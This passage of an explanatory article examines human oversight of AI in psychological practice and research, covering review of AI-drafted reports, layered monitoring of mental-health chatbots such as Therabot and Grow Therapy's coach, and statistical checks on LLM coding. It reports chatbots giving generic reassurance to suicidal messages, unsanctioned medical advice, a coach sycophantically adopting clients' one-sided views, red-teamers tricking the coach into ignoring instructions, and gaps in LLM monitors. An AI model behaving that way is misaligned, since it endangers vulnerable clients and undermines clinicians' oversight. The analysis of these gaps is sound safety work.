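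The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that days without AI are enough to maintain skill. Its doctors already had such days and found fewer adenomas on them. Practice without AI may help only if someone measures the results and tells the clinician how she did. Van de Sande and colleagues also want institutions to audit performance with and without AI separately, which would at least reveal a decline.

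A psychologist could write one report in ten without AI and ask a colleague to compare it with the file, using the same checklist as for her AI-assisted reports. A trainee should probably write most reports alone until a supervisor has seen that she can take a history, score the tests and defend a formulation. When she starts using AI, she can hand in her own formulation with the AI draft and explain any differences. Her supervisor can also give her drafts with planted errors to test whether she can review as well as write. These are reasonable guesses about what preserves or builds the skill, and they would be fairly cheap to test.

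### A procedure for an assessment report

Before opening the six-page ADHD draft, the psychologist writes a few lines, such as "Poor concentration, four hours' sleep since his father died in the spring, moderate depression score, childhood unknown. ADHD possible but not established." These lines record her first judgment and list what the report must contain.

| Step | What the psychologist does | Basis |
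|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a provisional answer to the referral question before seeing the draft | Evidence from trainee teachers, mainly for tools that are often wrong. The clinician trial favoured seeing an accurate AI first |
| 2 | Lists the facts that the report must include | Reasoning |
| 3 | Checks every score and factual statement against the file | Studies show that AI notes contain such errors, but not how many this check catches |
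| 4 | Looks in the draft for each fact on her list | Reasoning |
| 5 | Judges the diagnosis on the corrected facts, compares it with her provisional answer and writes down why she changed her mind, if she did | Evidence for having an earlier answer to compare. Reasoning for the written explanation |
| 6 | Has the software stop her from signing while a question about risk is unanswered | Evidence that interruptions prompt clinicians to act, but not that clients do better |
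| 7 | Saves the original draft so that a colleague can audit a random sample of reports | Reasoning and arithmetic |
| 8 | Takes part in tests with planted errors | Reasoning and arithmetic |
| 9 | Writes some reports without AI and gets feedback on them | Reasoning. The evidence on deskilling is mixed, and nobody has shown that this prevents it |

If she has only ten minutes, she should still do the first two steps, which take very little time, then check the scores and look for the facts on her list. That would be enough to find the misread T score and the missing remark about sleep. She would probably not have time to check every sentence about the man's history, so she might miss the invented teachers. She should wait to sign until she has checked those sentences too.

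## Oversight of AI that talks to clients

Every step in that procedure happens before the psychologist signs the report and the man and his doctor receive it. But when a chatbot answers a client, the client usually reads the reply before any professional does. A clinician who later finds an error has to repair its effects, because the client may already have followed the advice or decided that nobody took her seriously.

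Suppose a client tells her clinic's chatbot at two in the morning that she has been anxious all week and has started taking twice her prescribed dose of a sedative to sleep. The chatbot replies sympathetically and suggests a breathing exercise, but does not mention the dose.

### Four ways to supervise a chatbot

If a clinician must approve each message, she can stop this reply and send a better one. But the client, writing at two in the morning, then has to wait for her before getting each reply.

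In live monitoring, a clinician follows conversations as they happen. The client still receives the poor reply, but the clinician can step in a few minutes later and ask about the sedative. This works only if the clinician is on duty then and watching that conversation.

A clinician who reviews conversations afterwards might read this one at nine the next morning. She can phone the client and speak to the prescriber before the second night, but she is too late to help on the first. If the clinic reads only a sample of conversations, probably nobody will read this one. Sampling can still protect later clients, because reviewers who find several replies that overlook medication can ask the developer to fix the fault.

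| Arrangement | Can it stop a bad reply? | Can it limit harm to this client? | Can it reveal a repeated fault? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each message | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff record what they reject | The client waits for every reply |
| Live monitoring | No | Yes, within minutes | Yes, if staff compare notes | Staff must be on duty at all hours |
| Review afterwards | No | Yes, but hours or days later | Yes | Reading time |
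| Review of a sample | No | Only if the sample includes the conversation | Yes, if the fault is common enough | Most conversations go unread |

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of 21 mental health chatbots. In one, trained counsellors supervised the replies in real time. In two others, human moderators monitored conversations and reviewed content flagged by the software. Most of the studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. One chatbot answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

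### How staff supervised the Therabot trial

Therabot is a generative chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College developed to deliver a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. Heinz and colleagues published a randomised trial of it in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave 106 Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

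According to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, staff checked every reply after Therabot sent it and contacted the participant if it was inappropriate. They intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it had given medical advice. Olisaeloka and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop approach, but checking replies only after they are sent is human-on-the-loop oversight.

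The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* reports that the 95 percent of participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each. That is about 26,000 messages. If each got one reply, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. This low rate is reassuring for any single reply, but there were also 28 interventions among the 106 participants, or about one for every four.

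Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) puts the average reduction in depression symptoms at 51 percent, which includes improvement people might also have had on the waiting list. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compares the results to those of outpatient therapy, but the trial had no therapy group and so could not test that comparison.

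The supervision probably explains little of the fall in symptoms, because with only 28 interventions, most participants must have had little or no corrective contact with staff. It matters much more for safety. Staff read everything during the trial, so the trial does not show how safe Therabot would be without them. Nobody knows what would have happened to the participants who received wrong advice, at most 13 people, if staff had not corrected it. Heinz himself concludes that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

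Olisaeloka and colleagues also note that the Therabot trial excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. A clinic that offered a similar chatbot to everyone on its waiting list should therefore expect to intervene more often. It should also expect to intervene at inconvenient times, because participants used Therabot more at hours associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night.

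### Pilots with alerts instead of full reading

Other researchers have relied on alerts. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study, students used a chatbot as part of group cognitive behavioural therapy. Therapists could monitor the exchanges, and the software was meant to flag any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up. It raised no alerts for harmful content during the study. This could mean that there was nothing to flag or that the software missed something, and a small pilot cannot show which.

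In another pilot, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, eight percent of participants triggered a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that met the study's criteria for contacting the person. The participants were paid and used the chatbot for a limited time, so this is good evidence only that a small team can keep up with alerts from a small group. Two hours would be a long time for the client with the sedative, and the study did not test how staff would handle a real emergency.

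Harm is also hard to compare between studies, because none of those Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed explicitly defined an adverse event. They count the inappropriate medical advice Therabot gave in its trial as an adverse event, but *Breaking Barriers* cites the same trial as having had none.

None of these studies tested the effect of supervision itself. To do that, researchers would have to give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign the level of oversight. For instance, staff could read every conversation in one group and only flagged ones in the other. Researchers could then compare how many serious problems staff found in each group and how quickly staff responded.

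### Grow Therapy's limits and alerts

The largest account of a supervised chatbot comes from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians. Its app includes an AI "coach" for clients to use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 conversations over ten months. Three of the five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is working with it on other research.

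Before any client used the coach, Grow's psychologists wrote instructions for the LLM to help clients reflect and practise skills, and to refer them to their therapist for diagnosis, medication, changes to treatment and work on trauma. In a crisis, the coach should direct clients to their therapist and crisis resources. The company tests new versions on simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking too much of a prescribed drug. A separate LLM scores the coach's replies using criteria from the clinical team, and staff compare a sample of its scores with human ratings. Outside specialists also try to trick the coach into ignoring its instructions.

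These limits are useful, but the line between coaching and therapy is hard to draw. Scult and colleagues print a simulated conversation in which a student feels like a failure with any grade below an A. The coach asks what getting a B would mean about them, which is a standard technique in cognitive therapy. The automated evaluator rated the conversation "Good" for keeping within the coach's role. A psychologist or a Colorado licensing board might well call it therapy, and in Colorado a professional would then have to take part in real time.

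In Grow's second layer, another LLM screens each client message during the conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If it detects no safety issue, the coach's reply goes to the client. If the concern is lower-level, the client receives a question about their safety and information about support. If the concern is serious, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources such as the 988 suicide and crisis line, and notifies the therapist through her online portal. She then decides whether the client may use the coach again.

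Because the software can hold back a reply before the client reads it, she gets some of the protection of having a human approve each message, without the wait. But the second LLM checks the client's messages for signs of risk, so it can miss a harmful reply to a harmless message. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe two other chatbots, Woebot and Clare, whose software also filters the replies.

The notification does not guarantee that a person responds in time. If the software pauses the conversation about the sedative at two in the morning, the therapist may not open her portal until she starts work. Until then, the client has a crisis number but cannot talk to the coach. Scult and colleagues do not report how long therapists take to respond.

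### How Grow chooses which conversations clinicians read

In the third layer, another LLM scores every finished conversation for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a subset. They prioritize conversations with a safety event and read a larger share of conversations with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations to check the scoring.

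Reviewers confirmed a quality problem about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as low quality as in unflagged ones. The scoring is therefore much better than chance, provided that the reviewers did not simply agree with scores they could already see. But the ratio does not tell us what share of the problems the reviewers would find by reading only flagged conversations. This also depends on how many conversations the software flags:

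Share of problems in flagged conversations = 4f ÷ (1 + 3f), where f is the share of conversations flagged

Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and reviewers would find a problem in 20 percent of those and in 5 percent of the other 900. The flagged conversations contain 20 problems and the unflagged ones 45, so reviewers who read only the flagged conversations would see 31 percent of the problems. For them to see half, the software would have to flag 20 percent of all conversations at the same rates. Scult and colleagues write that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they do not report the number of conversations that the software flagged or the number that people read.

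They also give no rate of missed safety events, which is the most important missing number. Reviewers could estimate it from the random sample of unflagged conversations but, as with audits of signed notes, the sample would have to be large. Even if reviewers read 1,000 such conversations and found no missed event, there could still be roughly 1,000 among the 350,000.

The company's other results also come from automated scoring. In 61.9 percent of conversations, the client's language became more positive or hopeful by the end, and in 64.9 percent, the client expressed more readiness to act. These are changes in wording within a single conversation, with no comparison group, and clients can sound more hopeful after a reply that only told them what they wanted to hear.

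### Two faults that reviewers found

Grow's reviewers noticed that the safety software was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources when they did not need them. Such an interruption could easily frighten someone who already fears something is badly wrong with her, and it may teach her not to mention her symptoms. The company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions and no loss in detecting real concerns, but they give no figures for either.

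The reviewers also found that the coach tended to agree with clients' one-sided accounts of other people. Scult and colleagues illustrate this tendency with a simulated client who complains about a friend with bipolar disorder. The replies call the friend's behaviour unhealthy and suggest distance, without exploring other explanations. In real conversations, the coach increasingly adopted the client's view as it accumulated more of the client's messages. The company therefore reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could use, and reports a measurable improvement. However, a coach with less memory might also lose an earlier remark about drinking or self-harm.

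Neither fault would have been obvious to a therapist who read only her own clients' conversations, because a single needless referral looks like caution and a single sympathetic reply looks like support. Reviewers could recognise both faults because they had read many conversations, and Grow's third layer seems to have done what sampling does best, which is to find such patterns. It did not help the clients whose conversations had revealed the faults, except perhaps the next time they used the coach.

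A reviewer who has never met the client is also at a disadvantage, because they have to judge the coach's reply from the transcript alone. If a client complains to the coach that her husband controls everything, her therapist may know whether this is a new worry, an old quarrel or a sign of danger.

### Could people read every conversation?

Scult and colleagues argue that clinicians cannot review every AI output at this scale. For review afterwards, the arithmetic does not really support them. The 352,649 conversations over ten months come to about 1,160 a day. At an assumed five minutes each, the reading takes about 97 hours a day:

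1,160 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 97 hours

Twelve people working eight-hour days could do this. To cover weekends, the company would need about 17 full-time employees, and more if conversations take longer to read or the coach becomes more popular. That would be a substantial expense, but a feasible one for a company with 25,000 clinicians in its network.

The treating therapists, who know the clients, could also share the reading. More than half of Grow's clinicians, or at least 12,500, have a client who uses the coach. Divided among them, the conversations average about 28 per therapist over the ten months, or about 14 minutes of reading a month. Some would have many more, and the company would have to pay the therapists for their time.

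Approving each reply in advance is much harder. At ten replies per conversation and one minute per approval, the work would take about 193 hours a day. The company would also need enough people on duty at all hours, including the busiest, to keep clients from waiting. A between-session coach that answered only when a clinician was free would lose most of its purpose. Scult and colleagues are right about this kind of review.

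They also raise the problem of attention, citing research in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. Each of the twelve readers would read nearly 100 conversations a day, most of them unremarkable, so learned carelessness would be a serious risk. Readers can take breaks and reread a line, which people watching a live display cannot, but reading conversations all day, at five minutes each, is still dull work.

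Reading everything can still find more problems than selective reading, even when reviewers' attention is poor. In the invented example above, reviewers who read only the flagged 10 percent would find at most 31 percent of the problems, even with perfect attention. Tired reviewers who read everything and caught half would find 50 percent. They would need ten times as many hours, so selective reading finds more problems per hour. A company could reasonably choose it for that reason, as long as it did not also claim to find more problems overall.

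Olisaeloka and colleagues, who don't work for Grow, also think that staff probably can't read every interaction in real-world services. They suggest software that sorts conversations and sends the riskier ones to people, which is close to what Grow does, but they offer no workload figures. Staff also have to intervene when a conversation calls for it. If Grow's coach needed staff to intervene as often per person as Therabot did, the nearly 80,000 clients who used it in its first five months would have needed about 21,000 interventions. The real number may be far lower, since Therabot's users all had or were at high risk of a disorder and got daily prompts.

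A client who knows that her therapist or a company employee will read every word may leave out what they most need to know. Jacobson thinks people felt comfortable with Therabot partly because it would not judge them. Grow gives access only to the treating therapist and designated quality reviewers. This makes sense for privacy, but it would be harder to maintain with a dozen or more full-time readers.

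### AI therapy by telephone and the FDA

In August 2026, Limbic, a company that builds AI for mental health services, announced a service called Unpacked for older and disabled Americans on Medicare, the federal insurance programme. An AI voice agent conducts scheduled cognitive behavioural therapy sessions by telephone. The company says licensed clinicians review each patient's progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change the treatment or take it over. The rollout was to begin on August 27.

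Unpacked goes further than Grow's coach because Limbic openly calls the sessions therapy. Clinicians can hardly approve each sentence of a phone call before the patient hears it, so they are on the loop here too. Limbic's announcement contains no results.

Limbic has not had to obtain the usual FDA authorisation first because it is taking part in an FDA pilot called TEMPO (Mondaq, *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins*, 2026). The agency can agree not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while a company collects data from real use. The company must share these data and later apply for authorisation. The FDA plans to take about 40 companies, up to ten of them in behavioural health. If Unpacked's patients improve, the data will not show how much the clinicians contributed unless someone compares different levels of supervision.

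The FDA has not yet authorised any device based on generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The agency is taking comments until October 19, 2026 on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether to judge a device's risk by how autonomously it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

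The agency also asks whether advice to a patient is any less directive when it comes with a reminder to talk to a doctor. The question is relevant to Grow, whose coach often refers clients back to their therapist. A client may well act on a persuasive suggestion before the next session, even when reminded to discuss it with the therapist.

If the FDA does rely more on monitoring, it will need to know how many dangerous conversations produced no alert, a figure that companies now leave out. At a meeting of its advisers in November 2025, the agency named failure to detect suicidal thoughts as a hazard of these products, according to the National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026). A regulator can't identify that failure from the number of alerts alone.

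### Faster help and unread conversations

The best argument for letting some conversations go unread is that many people would otherwise get no help, or get it from something worse. Jacobson says there are on average 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider in the United States. Ramotar, Scult and colleagues point out in the company's white paper, *Responsible AI in mental health*, that even people in therapy usually see their therapist for only one of the week's 168 hours, and that many already use general-purpose chatbots between sessions. The client with the sedative cannot reach her therapist at two in the morning. If she would otherwise ask a chatbot her therapist knows nothing about, the coach is probably safer.

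Scult and colleagues did not compare the coach with a general-purpose chatbot or with no chatbot, so their study does not show whether it works better than either. Between-session help also improves access less than the shortage figures suggest, because Grow's coach is for people who already have a therapist, and most of the 1,600 patients per provider still need one.

Grow and Limbic both name a clinician as the person in charge, but calling her the final decision-maker for every conversation is an exaggeration, whoever turns out to be legally responsible. Ramotar and colleagues write that therapists have "visibility, control, and final decision-making authority over AI-supported interactions". A Grow therapist can open her clients' conversations and switch the coach off, but she cannot decide on a reply that the client has already read, and she may never learn of one that raised no alert.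 Under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, she has causal power over whether the client keeps using the coach, but epistemic access only to the conversations she opens or hears about.

She is in a better position if she chooses which clients may use the coach and reads more of the conversations of those at higher risk. She might read every conversation that a client with a history of self-harm has with the coach in the first two weeks, and skim an occasional one from a client who uses it to rehearse a difficult talk with his boss. She should also tell clients plainly which conversations she reads and when she sees alerts. The client with the sedative would then know at two in the morning that her therapist had not seen what she wrote, and that she had to call someone else if she needed help before nine.

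## Oversight when researchers use AI to code and analyse psychological data

Checking a sample works much better in research than it does for chatbot conversations, where it does little for the clients whose conversations nobody reads. A researcher who has an LLM code 1,000 therapy transcripts usually wants a conclusion about the whole set, such as how many clients express hopelessness or whether a treatment makes it less common. She doesn't have to find every wrong code if she can estimate how far off the codes are on average.

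A single striking mistake also matters less in research than in clinical work. If the LLM codes a client's joke about his football team as hopelessness, the result changes by a tenth of a percentage point. If it codes hopelessness slightly too often across the whole dataset, no single code looks strange, but the result may be wrong by several points. If it does this more in one treatment group than in the other, the study may reach the wrong conclusion about the treatment. In their explanation of Principle 6, Clinton and colleagues call human supervision especially important in the analysis of research data. But checking codes one by one for plausibility, as a clinician would, is a poor way to find this kind of bias.

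### Coding a random sample by hand

The researcher starts with a coding manual that defines the theme and settles borderline cases, such as whether to count a client who describes how hopeless he felt ten years ago. The human coders and the LLM should use the same manual. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) used three manuals from experimental economics as prompts, and the LLMs agreed with human coders on 82 to 88 percent of texts.

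An LLM can misapply even a good coding manual. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), an LLM assigned several codes more often than expected from the human-coded standard, although agreement on the test set was high. One common error was treating a passage that only discussed a criterion as if it applied that criterion. The equivalent in therapy transcripts would be coding hopelessness when a therapist explains the idea and the client says it doesn't fit him.

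Next, at least two people code a random sample of transcripts without seeing the LLM's codes, which might anchor their judgement just as an AI draft might anchor a psychologist's. The sample has to be random if the researcher wants to estimate how common the theme is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained coders worked blind on a sample that deliberately included many high- and low-scoring responses. This was a sensible way to test agreement across the range of scores, but, as the paper acknowledges, it could not show how common each type of response was.

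The researcher will probably revise the prompt after seeing where it fails, so she needs a second random sample for the final test. Otherwise she would be testing the prompt on the transcripts she used to improve it, and would underestimate its errors. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* kept back two-thirds of each dataset for this purpose.

### Why high agreement can hide a biased estimate

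Researchers usually report how well two coders agree as Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960. It allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets*, two people classified 51 transcripts, mainly by whether they were therapy sessions, and agreed on 44 of them (86.3 percent). Their kappa was 0.71, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call a kappa of 0.71 substantial.

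Kappa counts a disagreement the same way whichever coder found the theme, so it does not show whether one coder finds it more often than the other. In the following invented example, two LLMs code the same 100 randomly chosen transcripts for hopelessness, with human codes as the standard.

| | First LLM | Second LLM |
|---|---|---|
| People and LLM both find hopelessness | 20 | 17 |
| Only people find it | 4 | 7 |
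| Only the LLM finds it | 11 | 8 |
| Neither finds it | 65 | 68 |
| Agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Total found by people | 24 | 24 |
| Total found by the LLM | 31 | 25 |

For the first LLM, chance agreement is 0.24 × 0.31 + 0.76 × 0.69, or about 0.60, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or about 0.63. A researcher who chose the LLM with the higher kappa would choose this one, even though it overcounts by 7 percentage points. The second LLM makes just as many errors, but they nearly cancel out in the total.

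Kappa can also be low when an LLM correctly estimates how common a theme is. If people and an LLM each find a rare theme in 5 of 100 transcripts but agree on only 2 of those, they agree on 94 percent of all transcripts, but kappa is only 0.37. The LLM's estimate of 5 percent matches the people's, but it would be a poor guide to which clients to call, because it missed 3 of the 5 transcripts in which people found the theme. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends interpreting several measures of agreement together. The researcher should also publish how many transcripts were marked as containing the theme by both, by only the people, by only the LLM and by neither, because these four counts show which way the LLM errs.

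Agreement between two LLMs is a weaker check than agreement with people. On one code for counsellors' remarks in *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), two automatic judges had a weighted kappa of 0.728 with each other, while three coders with counselling training averaged only 0.13. The automatic judges were consistent, but their codes are hard to call accurate when trained people could barely agree on the right code. When trained coders disagree this much, the researcher should first rewrite the coding manual or drop the code.

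### From 30 percent to 23 percent

Suppose the researcher uses the first LLM, and it finds hopelessness in 30 percent of all 1,000 transcripts. In the random 100, it found hopelessness in 31 and people found it in 24, so she can use the difference to correct the overall figure:

Corrected estimate = LLM's rate in all transcripts + (people's rate in the sample − LLM's rate in the sample)

= 30 + (24 − 31) = 23 percent

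The sample happened to contain a slightly higher proportion of transcripts that the LLM codes as hopeless (31 percent) than the full set does. The correction allows for this, so the result is 23 percent rather than 24.

The estimate is uncertain because a different random sample of 100 transcripts would have given a different correction. For each hand-coded transcript, the people's code minus the LLM's is 1, 0 or −1, and these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Dividing by the square root of 100 and adjusting for the sample covering a tenth of the transcripts gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore about 16 to 30 percent. The LLM's original 30 percent is at the edge of this interval, so the evidence that it overcounts is suggestive but not conclusive.

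All of the LLM's codes together improve precision only about as much as hand-coding a little over 20 more transcripts. Without them, the researcher's 100 hand-coded transcripts would give an estimate of 24 percent, with an interval of about 16 to 32. For a margin of 3 percentage points either way, she would have to hand-code about 385 transcripts with the LLM's help or about 440 without it. An LLM that disagreed with people less often would save more work.

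Real errors can be much larger than 7 points. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, three LLMs coding opinions about abortion underestimated the share of texts opposing it by 24 to 40 points. The paper tested four ways of writing the prompt, and none solved the problem for every model.

### Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning

The calculation above is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a general method that statisticians introduced in 2023. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), it lets researchers use predictions from any machine-learning model and still calculate valid p-values and confidence intervals. The method works even if the LLM is biased, because the hand-coded sample measures the bias.

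Design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), extends the same idea to regressions. Its central step is to adjust the code of each transcript:

Adjusted code = LLM's code + (people's code − LLM's code) ÷ chance of being chosen for hand-coding

Transcripts that nobody hand-coded keep the LLM's code. In the example, each transcript had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each correction counts ten times. The adjusted codes add up to 300 − 10 × 7 = 230, which is again 23 percent of 1,000. The researcher can then use the adjusted codes as the outcome in a regression. Because the formula accounts for unequal chances, she can also hand-code more of the difficult transcripts, as long as she knows each transcript's chance of selection and none is zero. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the LLM's stated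 confidence to decide which texts people should code.

These methods correct the overall result but do not identify which of the 300 flagged clients feel hopeless. They also treat the human codes as correct. Liu (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested that assumption with 2,560 messages that educators had sent on an AI platform. Three trained people and five LLMs coded the messages, and an independent expert compared 855 pairs of codings without knowing their source. The people agreed with each other much more than with the LLMs, but the expert showed no clear preference, choosing the human coding in 51.5 percent of comparisons and the LLM coding in 48.5 percent. For several codes, the people had agreed on an interpretation that the expert rejected.

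Liu relied on a single expert, who may have had biases too. The corrected 23 percent is best understood as an estimate of what these coders would have found if they had read all 1,000 transcripts. If their manual wrongly excludes clients who express despair indirectly, the correction will reproduce that mistake.

### When errors differ between groups

The researcher may care more about whether a new treatment reduces hopelessness than about the overall rate. In the invented study, half of the transcripts come from clients who had the new treatment and half from clients who had the usual one. She hand-codes 50 transcripts from each group.

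| | New treatment | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| LLM's rate in all 500 transcripts | 32% | 28% |
| LLM's rate in the 50 hand-coded | 34% | 28% |
| People's rate in the same 50 | 18% | 30% |
| Corrected estimate | 16% | 30% |

The LLM finds slightly more hopelessness after the new treatment, but the corrected estimates suggest that the new treatment roughly halves it. This could happen if therapists in the new treatment routinely ask about hopelessness and the LLM codes talking about it as feeling it. The discrepancy does not show in the overall figures, which are the same as before, with a kappa of 0.63 and a corrected rate of 23 percent.

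The researcher should not announce yet that the treatment works. The difference is 14 points, but its 95 percent margin of error is also about 14 points because each group has only 50 hand-coded transcripts. She could check for similar errors by sex, age, language or therapist, but each extra comparison needs enough hand-coded transcripts in every group.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of 10,000 patients' notes, with a true treatment effect of 1.0. A coder that was right 85 percent of the time and made random errors produced an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were right about 94 percent of the time, but missed more cases in one group than in the other, produced estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. A researcher who chose the most accurate coder would therefore have got a worse estimate than one who chose the least accurate.

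Systematic errors can also create a false relationship between two things that an LLM codes. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used LLMs to measure therapists' behaviour, including empathy, in 1,573 sessions and examined how it related to clients' self-disclosure. In research of this kind, if an LLM scores both and gives articulate therapist-client pairs higher scores on everything, empathy and disclosure will seem related even if they are not. Hand-coding can reveal this only if it covers both measures in the same sessions.

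### How the choice of model and prompt can change the conclusion

A researcher who doesn't have people code a sample of the data cannot tell which LLM's codes are accurate. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often relying on LLM codes leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 LLMs and several prompts, and used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups. They then checked whether each LLM's codes led to the same conclusion as the human codes.

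The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about half the time. These figures average the risk of finding a difference where the human codes showed none and the risk of missing or reversing one they did show. GPT-4o, for example, produced a significant difference in 26 percent of cases where the human codes showed none. Where they did show one, it missed the difference in 32 percent of cases and reversed it in 4 percent. The 31 percent is therefore not the share of published LLM findings that are false, which also depends on how many tested hypotheses are true.

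Accurate coding did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some models scored 93 percent on a standard accuracy measure but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. High agreement among the human coders did not predict a lower risk of wrong conclusions.

Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from how a researcher set up the LLM, whether by accident or on purpose. A researcher could easily do this on purpose. By choosing among the models and prompts tested, they could produce a significant result for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, and reverse 68 percent of the real differences. A reader who sees only the chosen prompt would struggle to detect the manipulation.

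The tasks included humour detection and political ideology, but not therapy transcripts, and the newest commercial model was GPT-4o. Later models seem better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders of one dataset about as well as those coders agreed with each other (0.44 and 0.45, where 1 is perfect). In *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026), LLM estimates of policy positions correlated above 0.95 with estimates from a second run three months later, and results were consistent across models. These results are encouraging, but average agreement and stable estimates do not rule out errors that differ between treatment groups.

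Yang and Wang (2026) also found evidence that the choice of model still matters. They reanalysed a trial of a US reading programme with 5,494 pupils, in which trained people had scored the pupils' essays. The original effect was 0.44. When each of eight LLMs scored the essays instead, all the effects were positive and significant, but they ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. In their second reanalysis, of Russian television news, some models reversed the original finding.

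The reading trial is the closest of these reanalyses to psychology. Nobody seems to have repeated published psychotherapy findings with several LLMs, and studies of coding in psychology have mostly tested the codes rather than the conclusions drawn from them. In *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, Yim, Muran and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT rate 79 transcripts on how deeply clients engage with their own feelings, and found moderate agreement with the reference ratings. The transcripts came from the scale's own manual, so they may be clearer than ordinary sessions. A preregistered study described in the University of Marburg's *Neue Publikation zur Evaluierung von Large Language Models* (2026) examined how the model, answer format and examples affect ratings of the emotional tone of short phrases. Lin's depression ratings changed so much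 when he reversed the answer letters that researchers should not assume LLM coding is more reliable for therapy transcripts than for tweets.

### What to fix before the main analysis

Once the researcher has tested the prompt, she should record the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the planned analysis, preferably in a public registration, and not change them afterwards. If she changes the prompt after seeing whether the treatment worked, even with good reasons, she may be choosing the prompt that gives the result she hoped for. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which researchers commit to using a model that is not yet available, so they cannot test prompts on it first.

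Recording the version may not be enough if a company later changes or withdraws the model. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, recommend prioritising open models and standardising how researchers report their use. A team can also run an open model on its own computers, which allows it to analyse therapy transcripts without sending clients' words to a company.

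Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model and prompt tested, as well as the final choice. They also found that human codes alone are often better than human and LLM codes combined. With 100 human codes and no LLM, the false positive rate was about 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers added LLM codes without correction. Correction methods brought the rate close to the intended 5 percent, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. If a theme is common and the team can hand-code several hundred transcripts, it may not need an LLM.

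### What journals and ethics committees require

Journal policies concentrate on disclosure and authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommended in 2024 that authors who use AI to collect or analyse data describe this in their methods section. The committee holds human authors responsible for the accuracy of the work and does not allow AI to be an author, because AI cannot take that responsibility. APA's journals adopted similar rules on disclosure and authorship in 2023. An author can satisfy such rules by naming the LLM and accepting responsibility for the result, without hand-coding any transcripts.

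APA's ethics code has the same gap. Standard 8.10 forbids psychologists from fabricating data and requires them to take reasonable steps to correct significant errors they discover in published data. It does not require the check that would reveal an LLM's errors.

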